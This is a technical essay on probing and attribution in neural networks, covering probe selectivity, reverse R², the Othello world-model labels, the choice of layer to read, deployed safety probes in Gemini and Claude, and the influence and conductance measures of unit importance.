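One side wants to measure the total amount of information in a layer. The strongest probe is right for that, but the answer is known in advance. The other side wants to measure how easily a probe can read the information. That answer isn't known in advance, and the question has to specify how limited the probe is. "Readable by a linear probe" and "readable by a probe with ten hidden units" are separate findings, and neither is more correct than the other.

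Control tasks have also been criticised on narrower grounds. Accuracy on random labels depends partly on the representation, although the method treats it as a property of the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to an untrained model instead of a trained one. This makes sense because a probe can memorise a label for each word only if the representation makes the word easy to recognise. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that selectivity and the measure Pimentel and colleagues prefer have very similar errors once both use the same kind of score. In its experiments, however, the original forms of the two criteria agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 for English and 0.09 for French. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a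 survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy.

The example network fails this check completely. Four formulas each equal 1 for a single input and 0 for the other three:

- 1 − z1 + z2 for (0,0)
- z1 − z2 − z3 for (0,1)
- z3 − z2 for (1,0)
- z2 for (1,1)

Adding up the right components of z reproduces any set of yes-or-no labels for the four inputs, including random labels. A linear probe on z therefore scores 100% on every control task and has zero selectivity. Every yes-or-no property of the input, not just "exactly one", is easy to read from this layer.

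### Random features and the reverse test

Wide layers can have the same effect without any training, as seemed likely from the digit network. Each random unit computes a different nonlinear function of the input, and with enough units, some weighted sum of their outputs approximates almost any smooth function of the input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured how many units this takes.

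In their simulation, each example consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, called factors. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves scrambles them, and the result is the input to a network with ReLU units. The researchers trained some networks to output the two factors and left others with random weights. They then fitted a linear probe to recover the factors from each network's features. On the networks with random weights, the probe's R² reached about 1 at a width of roughly 100 units. From that width on, the R² could not be used to tell an untrained network from a trained one.

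They therefore also ran the prediction backwards. The usual forward R² measures how well the representation predicts the factors. The reverse R² measures how well the factors, which we can write as s, predict the whole representation:

reverse R² = 1 − (average of |z − (A·s + c)|²) / (average of |z − mean of z|²)

Here A and c are the weights and biases of the best linear prediction. The result is the share of the representation's total variance that is linear in the factors. At a width of 1,024 units, networks trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a reverse R² of 0.9935, those trained without it had 0.7841, and random ones had about 0.2. The forward R² was 1.000 for both trained versions. The researchers' explanation is that reading a factor from a direction in which the representation barely varies takes large weights, so penalising large weights pushes the factors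 into the directions in which it varies most.

Reverse predictivity is the first of their three diagnostics. The second, spectral concentration, uses the representation's principal components, which are the directions in which it varies most, in order. For r factors, it is the share of a component's variance that the factors predict linearly, averaged over the first r components. The third, generalisation to a new condition, is measured by training a probe on one kind of data and testing it on another. If the representation is little more than a linear image of the factors, all three should be high. In the simulation, the second and third separated trained from random networks well at small widths, but the gap narrowed at 1,024 units, and reverse R² separated them most.

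For real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one in a Western landscape. Every scene contains four people and two animals, whose positions give 12 factors. DINOv3-B/16, an image model whose representation has 768 numbers, gave these results, averaged over the two styles:

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
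| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when the style changes | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Twelve factors can account for at most 12 directions, so their share cannot exceed that of the 12 largest principal components, which is the ceiling in the third row. The two models look fairly similar on forward scores, but their reverse scores differ about eightfold. Pretraining clearly adds structure that random features lack, but the positions account for less than a fifth of the variation in the pretrained model, and a probe does not measure the rest.

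Five other image transformers showed the same pattern. Among the DINOv3 models, the largest had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained models reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling, while random ones reached 0.07 to 0.11.

The exceptions came from simpler pictures. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of single objects, DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse R² of 0.67 with random weights and 0.11 when pretrained, while both versions had a forward score of 0.96. Position, size and colour account for most of the variation in these images, so the raw pixels alone score 0.84, and a random network that stays close to its input also scores well. In two of the six pairings of a model with a simple dataset, whether the pretrained or the random version scored higher depended on how the researchers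 turned the factors into numbers. They conclude that a high score does not establish a linear image of the factors, and that a low score rules out only a linear image.

The head can also use a factor whose reverse R² is low. Suppose "exactly one" is the only factor in the example network. The averages of z1 and z3 are the same whether the answer is yes or no, so the factor predicts none of their variance, and it predicts only a third of the variance of z2. The reverse R² is therefore 1/15, or about 0.07, although "exactly one" is the network's entire output. The score also depends on the choice of coordinates. Replacing z1 with u1 = z1 − 2·z2 raises it to 5/11, or about 0.45, while the forward R² is still 1. A rotation would leave the score unchanged, but other changes of coordinates can alter it by giving some directions more variance and others less.

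Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, also predict representations from their contents, but in language models. Their sentences all have the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Each combination of a word and its role, such as "actor" as subject, gets a vector, and the vectors are fitted so that the sum of the three in a sentence approximates the model's representation of it. The fit had an R² above 0.60 for three large language models and above 0.90 for three models built to represent sentences. These figures are not comparable with those for images, because only the three words vary between sentences. Zhang and McCoy then calculated linear probes directly from the fitted vectors, and these performed about as well as trained probes.

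### Black or white, mine or yours

A probe's result also depends on how researchers label the property. The best-known case is a language model trained on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of moves until it could predict legal ones, then probed its layers for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. The researchers also tried probes with a hidden layer, using one probe per square according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). These did well, and the researchers concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

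Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the experiment with one change. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). At the best layer for each kind of probe, the accuracies were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
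| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

A disc's colour follows from its owner and the turn, but working it out is the "exactly one" task again. Black moves on odd turns, so a disc is black when either the disc is mine or the turn is even, but not both. If the representation stores the owner and the turn as two separate directions, no weighted sum of them gives the colour, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. The earlier nonlinear probes were therefore probably doing part of the computation themselves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which also found the linear version, points out that owner is the more natural label for this model. The model plays both sides in turn, and the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are one's own.

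Random features are an unlikely explanation here, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A linear probe on an untrained copy of the model reached at most 37% accuracy. Guessing the most likely state of each square at each turn reaches 61.8%, so a better probe could probably have got more out of the untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest applying their diagnostics to the Othello probes.

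Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use Othello to show how much depends on the choice of feature. They argue that the claim "the model represents this linearly" can be tested only after specifying the model, the location within it, the exact definition of the feature and the dataset. On their account, the 75% and 99.6% results answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other.

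Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board by pushing its activations along the probe's directions, and its moves changed to fit the altered board. This did not explain all of the model's play, because in the second half of the game the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. The researchers suggest that when few squares are empty, the model may find legal moves in a simpler way that doesn't need the whole board.

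## Which layer to read

Many people use a trained network only as a source of features. The network turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, and they train a small classifier on those numbers for a new task. A linear probe's accuracy then matters whether or not the network's own head uses the same information. The user has to choose which layer to take the numbers from, and usually chooses the last.

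Training fits the last layers to the training task, so an earlier layer may suit a different task better. In the example network, x1 can be read from the hidden layer but not from the output.

### Middle layers and entropy

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text tasks, including classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides; and Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention. On nearly every task, an earlier layer did better than the last one. Using the best layer instead of the last improved the average score by 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found a gain of at least 2% in three architectures.

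To explain the result, Skean and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its representations. Put the representations of several tokens or texts into a matrix M, one per row, and let K = M·Mᵀ, which holds the dot product of every pair of rows. The eigenvalues λ1, λ2, … of K give the amount of spread along a set of perpendicular directions, and pi = λi / (λ1 + λ2 + …) is each direction's share. The matrix-based entropy is

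S_α(M) = 1/(1 − α) · log(p1^α + p2^α + …)

The researchers mostly use the limit as α approaches 1, where this becomes −(p1·log p1 + p2·log p2 + …). It is zero when all the representations lie along one direction and log r when they spread equally over r directions.

In the example network, the four inputs have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The hidden layer has shares of about 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, which gives 0.47 bits. By this measure the hidden layer is more compressed, although it still distinguishes all four inputs and makes "exactly one" readable. Entropy also depends on the choice of coordinates. Replacing z1 with u1 = z1 − 2·z2 raises the hidden layer's entropy to 1.11 bits, but every linear probe does exactly as well as before. Entropy therefore describes the shape of a layer's representations, not how much information they contain about the input.

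The entropy of Pythia's token vectors within a single text drops sharply in the middle layers, a pattern the researchers call a compression valley. The drop is larger in larger Pythia models and in texts that repeat tokens. According to them, the middle layers discard noise and keep what is useful for many tasks, while the final layers specialise in predicting the next token.

The valley cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's curve is fairly flat, yet both models also have earlier layers that beat the last. The evidence linking the measures to task scores comes mainly from one model, Pythia-410M. In that model, task scores were most strongly linked to measures other than entropy, such as how sharply the vectors change direction from token to token and how little they change when a few characters of the text are altered.

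### Places inside a block

Each transformer block produces several intermediate results that can differ a great deal, so the choice involves more than depth. In the example network's hidden layer, a linear probe for "exactly one" has an R² of 0 before ReLU and 1 after it.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 linear probes at eight places in every block. The places include the attention output, the feedforward layer before and after its activation function, and the residual stream. Their baseline is the stream after the last block. For layer l and place m, the gain is

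g(l, m) = accuracy(l, m) − accuracy(last layer, residual stream)

and the attainable gain is the largest g over all layers and places. It reached about 10 percentage points in image models and 4 in language models. The researchers then looked for one fixed place that would capture much of this gain without a search.

| | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 9 |
| Datasets or tasks | 18 | 24 |
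| Fixed choice | Feedforward activations in the last block | Normalised stream entering the feedforward layer, at 60% depth |
| Share of attainable gain from the fixed choice | 41.9% | 86.0% |
| Share from the best layer of the residual stream | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| Share from the best layer at the fixed choice's place | 78.1% | 99.8% |

For both language and image models, the fixed choice did better on average than a search over every layer of the residual stream. It improved on the baseline for all nine language models, by 2.4 points on average, and for 64% of the 270 pairs of image model and dataset.

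Neither fixed choice is a valid cut, because the residual stream carries information past both places, and a head would need that information to compute the network's output. A probe can still read the values at either place, because it doesn't have to reproduce that output.

Width may account for some of the gain in image models. In the 307-million-parameter ViT, an image transformer, the feedforward layer has 4,096 activations per image patch, while the stream has 1,024 numbers. Wide layers of random ReLU units can make many properties linearly readable without any training. The feedforward sums before the activation function are just as wide, but they were the best place to read in only 0.4% of pairings. This is compatible with the random-feature effect, because those sums are a linear function of the normalised stream, so a linear probe can't read anything from them that it couldn't read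 from the normalised stream. Probing a feedforward layer with random weights would show how much of the gain depends on training.

### Distance from the training data

In the image models, the attainable gain was larger on datasets where transfer was harder. Odonnat and colleagues define a dataset's difficulty as the baseline probe's average error over all 15 models, and the rank correlation between difficulty and gain was 0.87. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv2, the gain was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, and 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of rough line drawings.

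Part of this correlation is arithmetic. The baseline already scores 99.0% on CIFAR-10, so no other layer could add more than one point. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which probes were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted copies. As the corruption grew worse, the gain increased and the best place to probe moved to earlier layers, a shift that limited room for improvement can't explain.

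These findings conflict with what Skean and colleagues concluded about image models. In their tests, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. Only AIM, which predicts each image patch from the patches before it, peaked midway, and its entropy dipped there too. They concluded that this autoregressive training causes the middle layers to do best. But Odonnat and colleagues found that earlier layers clearly beat the last one on Quickdraw in all four of their model families, including ViT and DINOv2.

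The choice of test data probably explains most of the difference. Skean and colleagues tested their image models only on ImageNet-1k. Odonnat and colleagues' ViT was trained on ImageNet-21k, which contains ImageNet-1k, so one would expect its last layer to do well on that dataset. They also probed a small ViT before and after fine-tuning (further training on the new task). Before fine-tuning, the last layer did well on familiar kinds of images, but earlier layers did better on corrupted ones. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer on all four datasets.

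The ImageNet results may therefore be correct, but autoregressive training is not the only cause. The 307-million-parameter version of AIMv2, an autoregressive family, had an average attainable gain of 1.8 points, compared with 4.4 for the ViT of that size. The ViT was trained on less than a tenth as much image data, and the gains include those from reading at places inside blocks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

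### Predicting the best layer without labels

Finding the best layer usually means training a probe on every one, which requires labelled examples. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) asked whether the shape of the representations could identify it instead. They first plotted 617 curves of probe performance against depth, from 25 text models and 13 datasets. Each curve covers one combination of model, dataset, type of probe and way of turning token vectors into a single vector. The table shows which third of the model contained the peak.

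| Task | Curves | Early (%) | Middle (%) | Late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 287 | 42 | 10 | 48 |
| Classifying pairs of texts | 158 | 13 | 30 | 56 |
| Rating similarity | 82 | 13 | 40 | 46 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33 | 34 | 32 |
| All | 617 | 30 | 23 | 48 |

Peaks are least common in the middle third of the layers. This conflicts less with Skean and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because they count every layer before the last as intermediate, which includes much of the late third. Among 383 curves from BERT-like encoders, the last layer was best in only 23.5%. The models also differ from theirs, since only 48 of the 617 curves came from next-token transformers, all on multiple-choice questions.

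The best layer to read depends as much on how one combines the token vectors as on the task. When the researchers averaged all the token vectors, 61% of the curves peaked early. When they used the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text, 67% peaked late. This makes sense because attention takes several layers to gather information into one token, whereas an average collects it from every position at once.

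Batra and colleagues' label-free score, the Stable Geometry Index, is a sum of four terms:

G = R + C + S + P

C, like matrix-based entropy, is larger when the representations spread over many directions. R is larger when the amounts of spread, sorted by size, depart from a simple power law. S is larger when no direction is extremely weak compared with the strongest and when neighbouring points spread in many directions. P is larger for layers about 80% of the way through the model, where earlier probing studies often found the best results. The method computes the score for every layer and picks the layer with the highest score.

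On the 383 encoder curves, the layer chosen by the index beat the last layer by 1.20 points on average. The best layer beat the last layer by 3.00 points, so the index recovered 40% of the possible gain. It picked the best layer 28.5% of the time, and one of the best three 51.7% of the time, against 38.9% for always taking the last. Entropy alone did 0.29 points worse than the last layer.

Geometry therefore helps only modestly. Without P, which is based on earlier labelled results rather than the shape of the representations, the gain falls to 0.73 points. The full index gained only 0.11 points for next-token transformers and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. Some of these cases left little room for improvement. With one way of reading the next-token transformers, the first third of the layers always included one within one point of the best.

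### Choosing on separate data

The best layer's test score overstates what a user can expect. Suppose that a probe on any of 24 layers would be right 80% of the time in the long run, and that the test has 500 examples. Each measured accuracy then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the 24 errors were independent, the highest score would average about 83.5%, although no layer is better than another. In general,

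average of (highest test score) ≥ highest of (average test scores)

Layers of one network tend to fail on the same examples, so the real excess is usually smaller. The excess grows with the number of places compared, and a 40-layer model has 320 places in Odonnat and colleagues' scheme.

A fair estimate needs separate sets of examples for training the probes, choosing the layer, and measuring the chosen probe once. Odonnat and colleagues describe their attainable gains as upper bounds because finding them requires the test scores. They also picked their two fixed choices after seeing those scores. A single rule for many models leaves much less room for luck than a separate choice for each dataset, but measuring how well the rules generalize requires new models and datasets. Luck also inflates the attainable gain, which makes the fixed choices' shares of it look smaller than they are.

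The Stable Geometry Index chooses a layer without seeing test scores, but its creators supported the formula by comparing variants on the same 383 curves. They then applied it to four larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and the layer it chose beat the last layer in each. This evidence is more independent, but it comes from only 57 comparisons.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to the choice of random starting point in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data, and reported its error on separate test data. Another starting point often did much better on the test data, but nobody could have known which one in advance.

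### Probes in deployed products

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one fixed layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the model computes those activations anyway, a probe adds very little work, whereas asking a language model to judge each request means running another model. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

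| Classifier | Weighted test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe averaged over all tokens | 6.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asked to judge | 3.71 |
| Selected probe | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 2.04 |

The selected probe has a small network of its own and gives some tokens more weight than others. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. The error in the table weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it is not the share of requests the probe gets wrong. On short requests, the probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary ones and missed 8.6% of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of attacks but raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary requests. The researchers chose this type of probe after comparing several on the test data, so its true error may be slightly higher.

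The two kinds of classifier work best together. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the measured error was lower than with either alone. The researchers also report that combining the two can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error are wide.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes on a model's intermediate activations performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. A detector made by retraining only the model's final layer did better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

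The company's later system uses every layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) join the activations of all layers into one long list and train a linear probe on it to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Probes on fewer layers consistently missed more of these exchanges. In principle, a probe on all layers can match a probe on any one of them by setting its weights on the other layers to zero, but the extra weights make overfitting easier. Using more layers does not always help. When Batra and colleagues trained a weighted average of all layers, it scored 0.683, below the 0.692 of the last layer alone.

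Even with every layer, the probe is cheap. It needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer takes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic tried the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the two decided those cases together. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for the first version.

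## How much the output depends on one internal unit

A probe's accuracy does not show which units the head uses. The head's own gradients give more direct evidence. Leino and colleagues turned such gradients into a measure of importance called influence. For unit j at the slice s = ⟨g, h⟩, it is

χ_j(s, P) = average of ∂g/∂z_j at z = h(x), over inputs x drawn from P

The distribution of interest, P, specifies which inputs the analysis covers and how much weight each one has. To compute the influence, one runs each input up to the cut, takes the gradient of the head's output with respect to unit j there, and averages the gradients over P.

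The example network's head, z1 − 2·z2 + 0·z3, has the same gradient everywhere, so the influences are (1, −2, 0) for any P. In the changed coordinates, where the head is u1 = z1 − 2·z2, the influences are (1, 0, 0). A ranking of units by influence therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

Influence also depends on how the head treats values that h never produces. The gradient for z2 measures how the output changes when z2 rises and z1 stays fixed, but no change of input can produce that combination. If the head is replaced with z1 − 2·ReLU(z1 − 1), the network's output stays the same for every input, but z2 has zero influence because the new head doesn't use it.

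### Choosing a quantity and a set of inputs

The head has to return a single number, the quantity of interest. For an image classifier, this could be the score for "cat", which helps explain why the model detects a cat in a picture. It could also be the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", which helps explain how the model distinguishes the two.

Leino and colleagues showed the difference on VGG16, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They measured the influence of units in a middle layer, then used the influence of the pixels on the top units, those with the most influence, to find the part of the photograph that those units respond to. When they measured influence on the score for "sports car", the top two units for one photograph responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible has too. When they used the score for "sports car" minus the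 score for "convertible", the top unit responded to the hard roof. They illustrated this on a few photographs and did not measure how often it holds.

The distribution of interest determines how general the explanation is. If it contains a single input, influence is the gradient at that input. If it covers all pictures of cats, influence shows which units usually matter for cats, and if it covers the whole dataset, influence shows which units matter in general.

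Averaging can also hide an effect, so an influence of zero doesn't always mean that a unit has no effect. In the trivial slice of the example network whose representation is the input itself, the output rises with x1 when x1 + x2 is below 1 and falls with x1 when the sum is above 1. If P spreads the inputs evenly over the square from (0,0) to (1,1), half of the gradients are +1 and half are −1, so they cancel out and x1 has an influence of zero. If P includes only inputs whose sum is below 1, the influence is +1.

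### Five axioms

One could also average the gradient's absolute value, or multiply the gradient by the unit's value. Leino and colleagues defend the plain average by listing properties that a measure of influence should have and proving that no other measure has them all. In the table, χ_i(f, P) is the influence of input i on the output of f.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Linear agreement | In a linear model, the influence of an input is its weight | If f(x) = α1·x1 + … + αn·xn, then χ_i(f, P) = αi |
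| Distributional marginality | Only the gradients at inputs that P includes matter | If ∂f1/∂xi = ∂f2/∂xi with probability 1 under P, then χ_i(f1, P) = χ_i(f2, P) |
| Distribution linearity | The influence over a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the separate influences | If P = Σ w_a·P_a, then χ_i(f, P) = Σ w_a·χ_i(f, P_a) |
| Slice invariance | Two slices that are equivalent for a unit give it the same influence | χ_j(s1, P) = χ_j(s2, P) |
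| Preprocessing | If the other inputs always determine input i, its influence is the same whether the network receives it or computes it | χ_i(f1, P) = χ_i(s, P), where s = ⟨f1, h⟩ and h fills in xi from the other inputs |

The first three axioms determine the measure for inputs. Suppose first that the distribution P contains a single point a, and let c be the gradient of f with respect to xi at a. By linear agreement, the linear function c·xi has influence c. This function and f have the same gradient with respect to xi at a, the only point in P, so by distributional marginality f also has influence c. Every distribution is a mixture of single points, so by distribution linearity the influence is the average of the gradients over the distribution.

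The paper's second theorem, which covers internal units, is false as printed. It states that the average gradient of the head is the only measure that satisfies slice invariance and preprocessing. A measure that scores every input and every unit zero also satisfies both axioms, and so does three times the influence, because each axiom only requires two scores to be equal.

The proof assumes all five axioms because it uses the formula for inputs, which rests on the other three. It starts with the slice that singles out unit j, whose representation consists of x and z_j. The head of this slice is a function with x and z_j as inputs, and x always determines z_j. By the preprocessing axiom, z_j therefore has the same influence whether it is treated as an internal unit or as an input to the head. The formula for inputs gives that influence as the average gradient. The new slice is equivalent to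 the original one for unit j, so by slice invariance the same result holds for the original.

### Switching off units in order of influence

Leino and colleagues tested whether influential units matter across a whole class of images. They chose five ImageNet classes at random and cut VGG16 at its first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units. They then set units to zero, starting with the most influential, and recorded how fast the score for the predicted class fell. They ranked the units in two ways, separately for each image and once per class by average influence over the class's images. For comparison, they did the same with pixels, ranked by integrated gradients, the best of the pixel methods they had tried.

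The class ranking worked almost as well as the separate rankings for internal units, but not for pixels. Removing internal units also lowered the score faster than removing pixels did.

The small gap matters because one ranking can suit every image only if the images depend on largely the same units. If VGG16 used different units to recognise one chainsaw by its chain and another by its handle, the class ranking would place many units near the top that matter little for a given image, and the score would fall slowly. A ranking of pixels has this problem, since the same pixel may show the chain in one photograph and the background in another. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the layer's units capture something common to the images of a class. It does not show that each unit stands for a concept a person would recognise, because a unit that responds to an odd mixture of features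 could also be useful for a whole class.

The faster fall is weaker evidence because the two curves differ both in what the researchers removed and in how they ranked it. One would also expect units close to the output to affect it more than pixels do.

### An objection about signs

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, objected that influence can have the wrong sign. Their example is a network with one hidden unit:

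h(x) = −x, g(z) = z

When the input is 1, the unit and the output are both −1. The gradient of g is 1 everywhere, so the unit's influence is +1 for any distribution. The researchers consider it highly undesirable that the layer's only unit gets a positive score when the output is negative.

They propose a different measure, conductance, which builds on integrated gradients. Integrated gradients compares an input x with a baseline x′ that carries little information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and gives input i the score

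IG_i = (xi − x′i) · (average of ∂f/∂xi along the line)

By the chain rule, ∂f/∂xi is a sum with one term for each hidden unit, ∂g/∂z_j · ∂z_j/∂xi. Conductance keeps only the term for unit j and adds up the results over all inputs:

Cond_j = Σ_i (xi − x′i) · (average of ∂g/∂z_j · ∂z_j/∂xi along the line)

In the one-unit network with baseline 0, the conductance is 1 · (1 · (−1)) = −1, which matches the output. This is a case of a general property called completeness. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the output:

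Cond_1 + Cond_2 + … = f(x) − f(x′)

For the example network with baseline (0,0), where the output is 0, the scores are:

| Input | Conductance of (z1, z2, z3) | Sum = output | Influence of (z1, z2, z3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, −2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, −2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, −2, 0) | 0 | (1, −2, 0) |

For the input (0,1), z2 stays at 0 along the whole path from the baseline, so its conductance is 0. Its influence is still −2, because the output would fall if z2 rose.

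### Saturation

Dhamdhere and colleagues also argue against two simpler scores: the unit's activation, and its gradient multiplied by its activation. An activation after ReLU is never negative, so it cannot show whether a unit raises or lowers the output. Gradient × activation fails when the output has stopped responding. Suppose that

z = 2x, output = min(z, 1)

At x = 1, z is 2 and the output is at its maximum of 1. A small change in z has no effect, so the gradient and gradient × activation are both 0, even though removing z would reduce the output to 0. As x increases from the baseline of 0, the output rises with z until x = 0.5. Conductance includes this part of the path, so it gives the unit a score of 1.

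The paper prints max(z, 1) where its description requires min(z, 1). With max, the output at x = 1 would be 2 and the gradient 1, so nothing would be saturated. Influence can also detect the unit's effect here if P covers the line from the baseline. With min, the gradient is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half, so the influence is 1/2.

Gradient × activation can also be far too large. If the output is max(z − 1, 0) and z = x = 1.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient × activation is 1 × 1.01 = 1.01. Conductance gives 0.01. The paper's example uses an input just below 1, where the gradient is actually 0, but its objection holds for inputs just above 1.

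### Predicting what happens when a unit is gone

Dhamdhere and colleagues used ablation to compare the scores on real networks. They removed one filter at a time (a filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places) and recorded how far the logit of the top label fell. They tested an Inception image classifier on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and correlated their conductances with the drops in the logit, then repeated the process with the other scores. They also used 100 sentences to test a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

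| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Gradient × activation did best, but the researchers warn that this is partly an artefact of the test. Removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient with a large step, and gradient × activation is a linear estimate of the drop when a unit is set to zero. They therefore use the test only to separate conductance and gradient × activation from the other two scores.

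The test also favours conductance over influence. Removing a unit takes away its whole contribution, which is close to what conductance measures. Influence measures the effect of a small change of the same size in every unit, and the experiment made no such changes. The researchers also computed influence only along the line from a baseline, which is one of many distributions the definition allows. Captum, a software library for explaining networks, also implements only this version. The researchers attribute the negative correlation for reviews to scaling terms that conductance includes and influence leaves out. One of these terms comes from the word vectors, whose values are mostly negative in this network.

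Conductance was much better than influence at finding the filters that matter to a decision. Removing filters in order of conductance, highest first, changed the label after an average of 3.7 filters, and only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than 10. Removing the ten filters with the highest influence changed the label for only 5 photographs.

Gradient × activation did as well as conductance in a test that removed many units at once, so its success does not come only from removing units one by one. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used a network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset 10% of a layer's units to the values they have for a black image and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores. In the first layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the gradient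 multiplied by the change in activation. In the second, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. The researchers warn, however, that saturation can make the simpler score misleading in other cases. DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes differences from the baseline back through the network, had lower errors of 422.2 and 145.7. It was also much faster, at 15 seconds against 564, but it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

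### Predicting the class from a few filters

In the version published a year later, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) left out the ablation experiments and kept a different test. They used each score to pick a few filters to distinguish five kinds of image, such as five types of boat, and trained a linear classifier on only those filters. Each kind had about 30 images for training and 20 for testing. The accuracies below combine four such tasks.

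| Score used to pick filters | Accuracy with 5 filters (%) | Accuracy with 20 filters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 60.5 |
| Influence | 48.5 | 72.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 87.8 |

With so few test images, the gap between conductance and gradient × activation at 20 filters could be chance, but conductance's 20-point lead over influence at five filters is too large for that. Influence probably does worse because it ignores how active a filter is. A filter that hardly ever responds to boats can have a steep gradient for "boat" and still be useless for recognising one. When the task was sorting questions by the type of answer they need, conductance's lead with five filters was smaller, at 86.6% against 80.6%.

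### Sensitivity and contribution

In reply to the objection, Leino and colleagues distinguish influence from attribution. Influence is how sensitive the output is to a unit, and attribution is how much of the output is due to that unit. Because attributions are amounts, they should add up to the total, but this reason doesn't apply to influence.

They add that even measures of contribution do not always satisfy completeness, and give an example from voting theory. Game theorists use power indices to measure how much each voter can affect a result. Philip Straffin compared two of these indices, only one of which satisfies completeness, and proved that the right index to use depends on how independently the voters decide.

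In the network with h(x) = −x, both scores are correct. Raising z from −1 to −0.9 raises the output by 0.1, which matches the influence of +1. The value of z is 1 lower than at the baseline, and this lowers the output by 1, which matches the conductance of −1.

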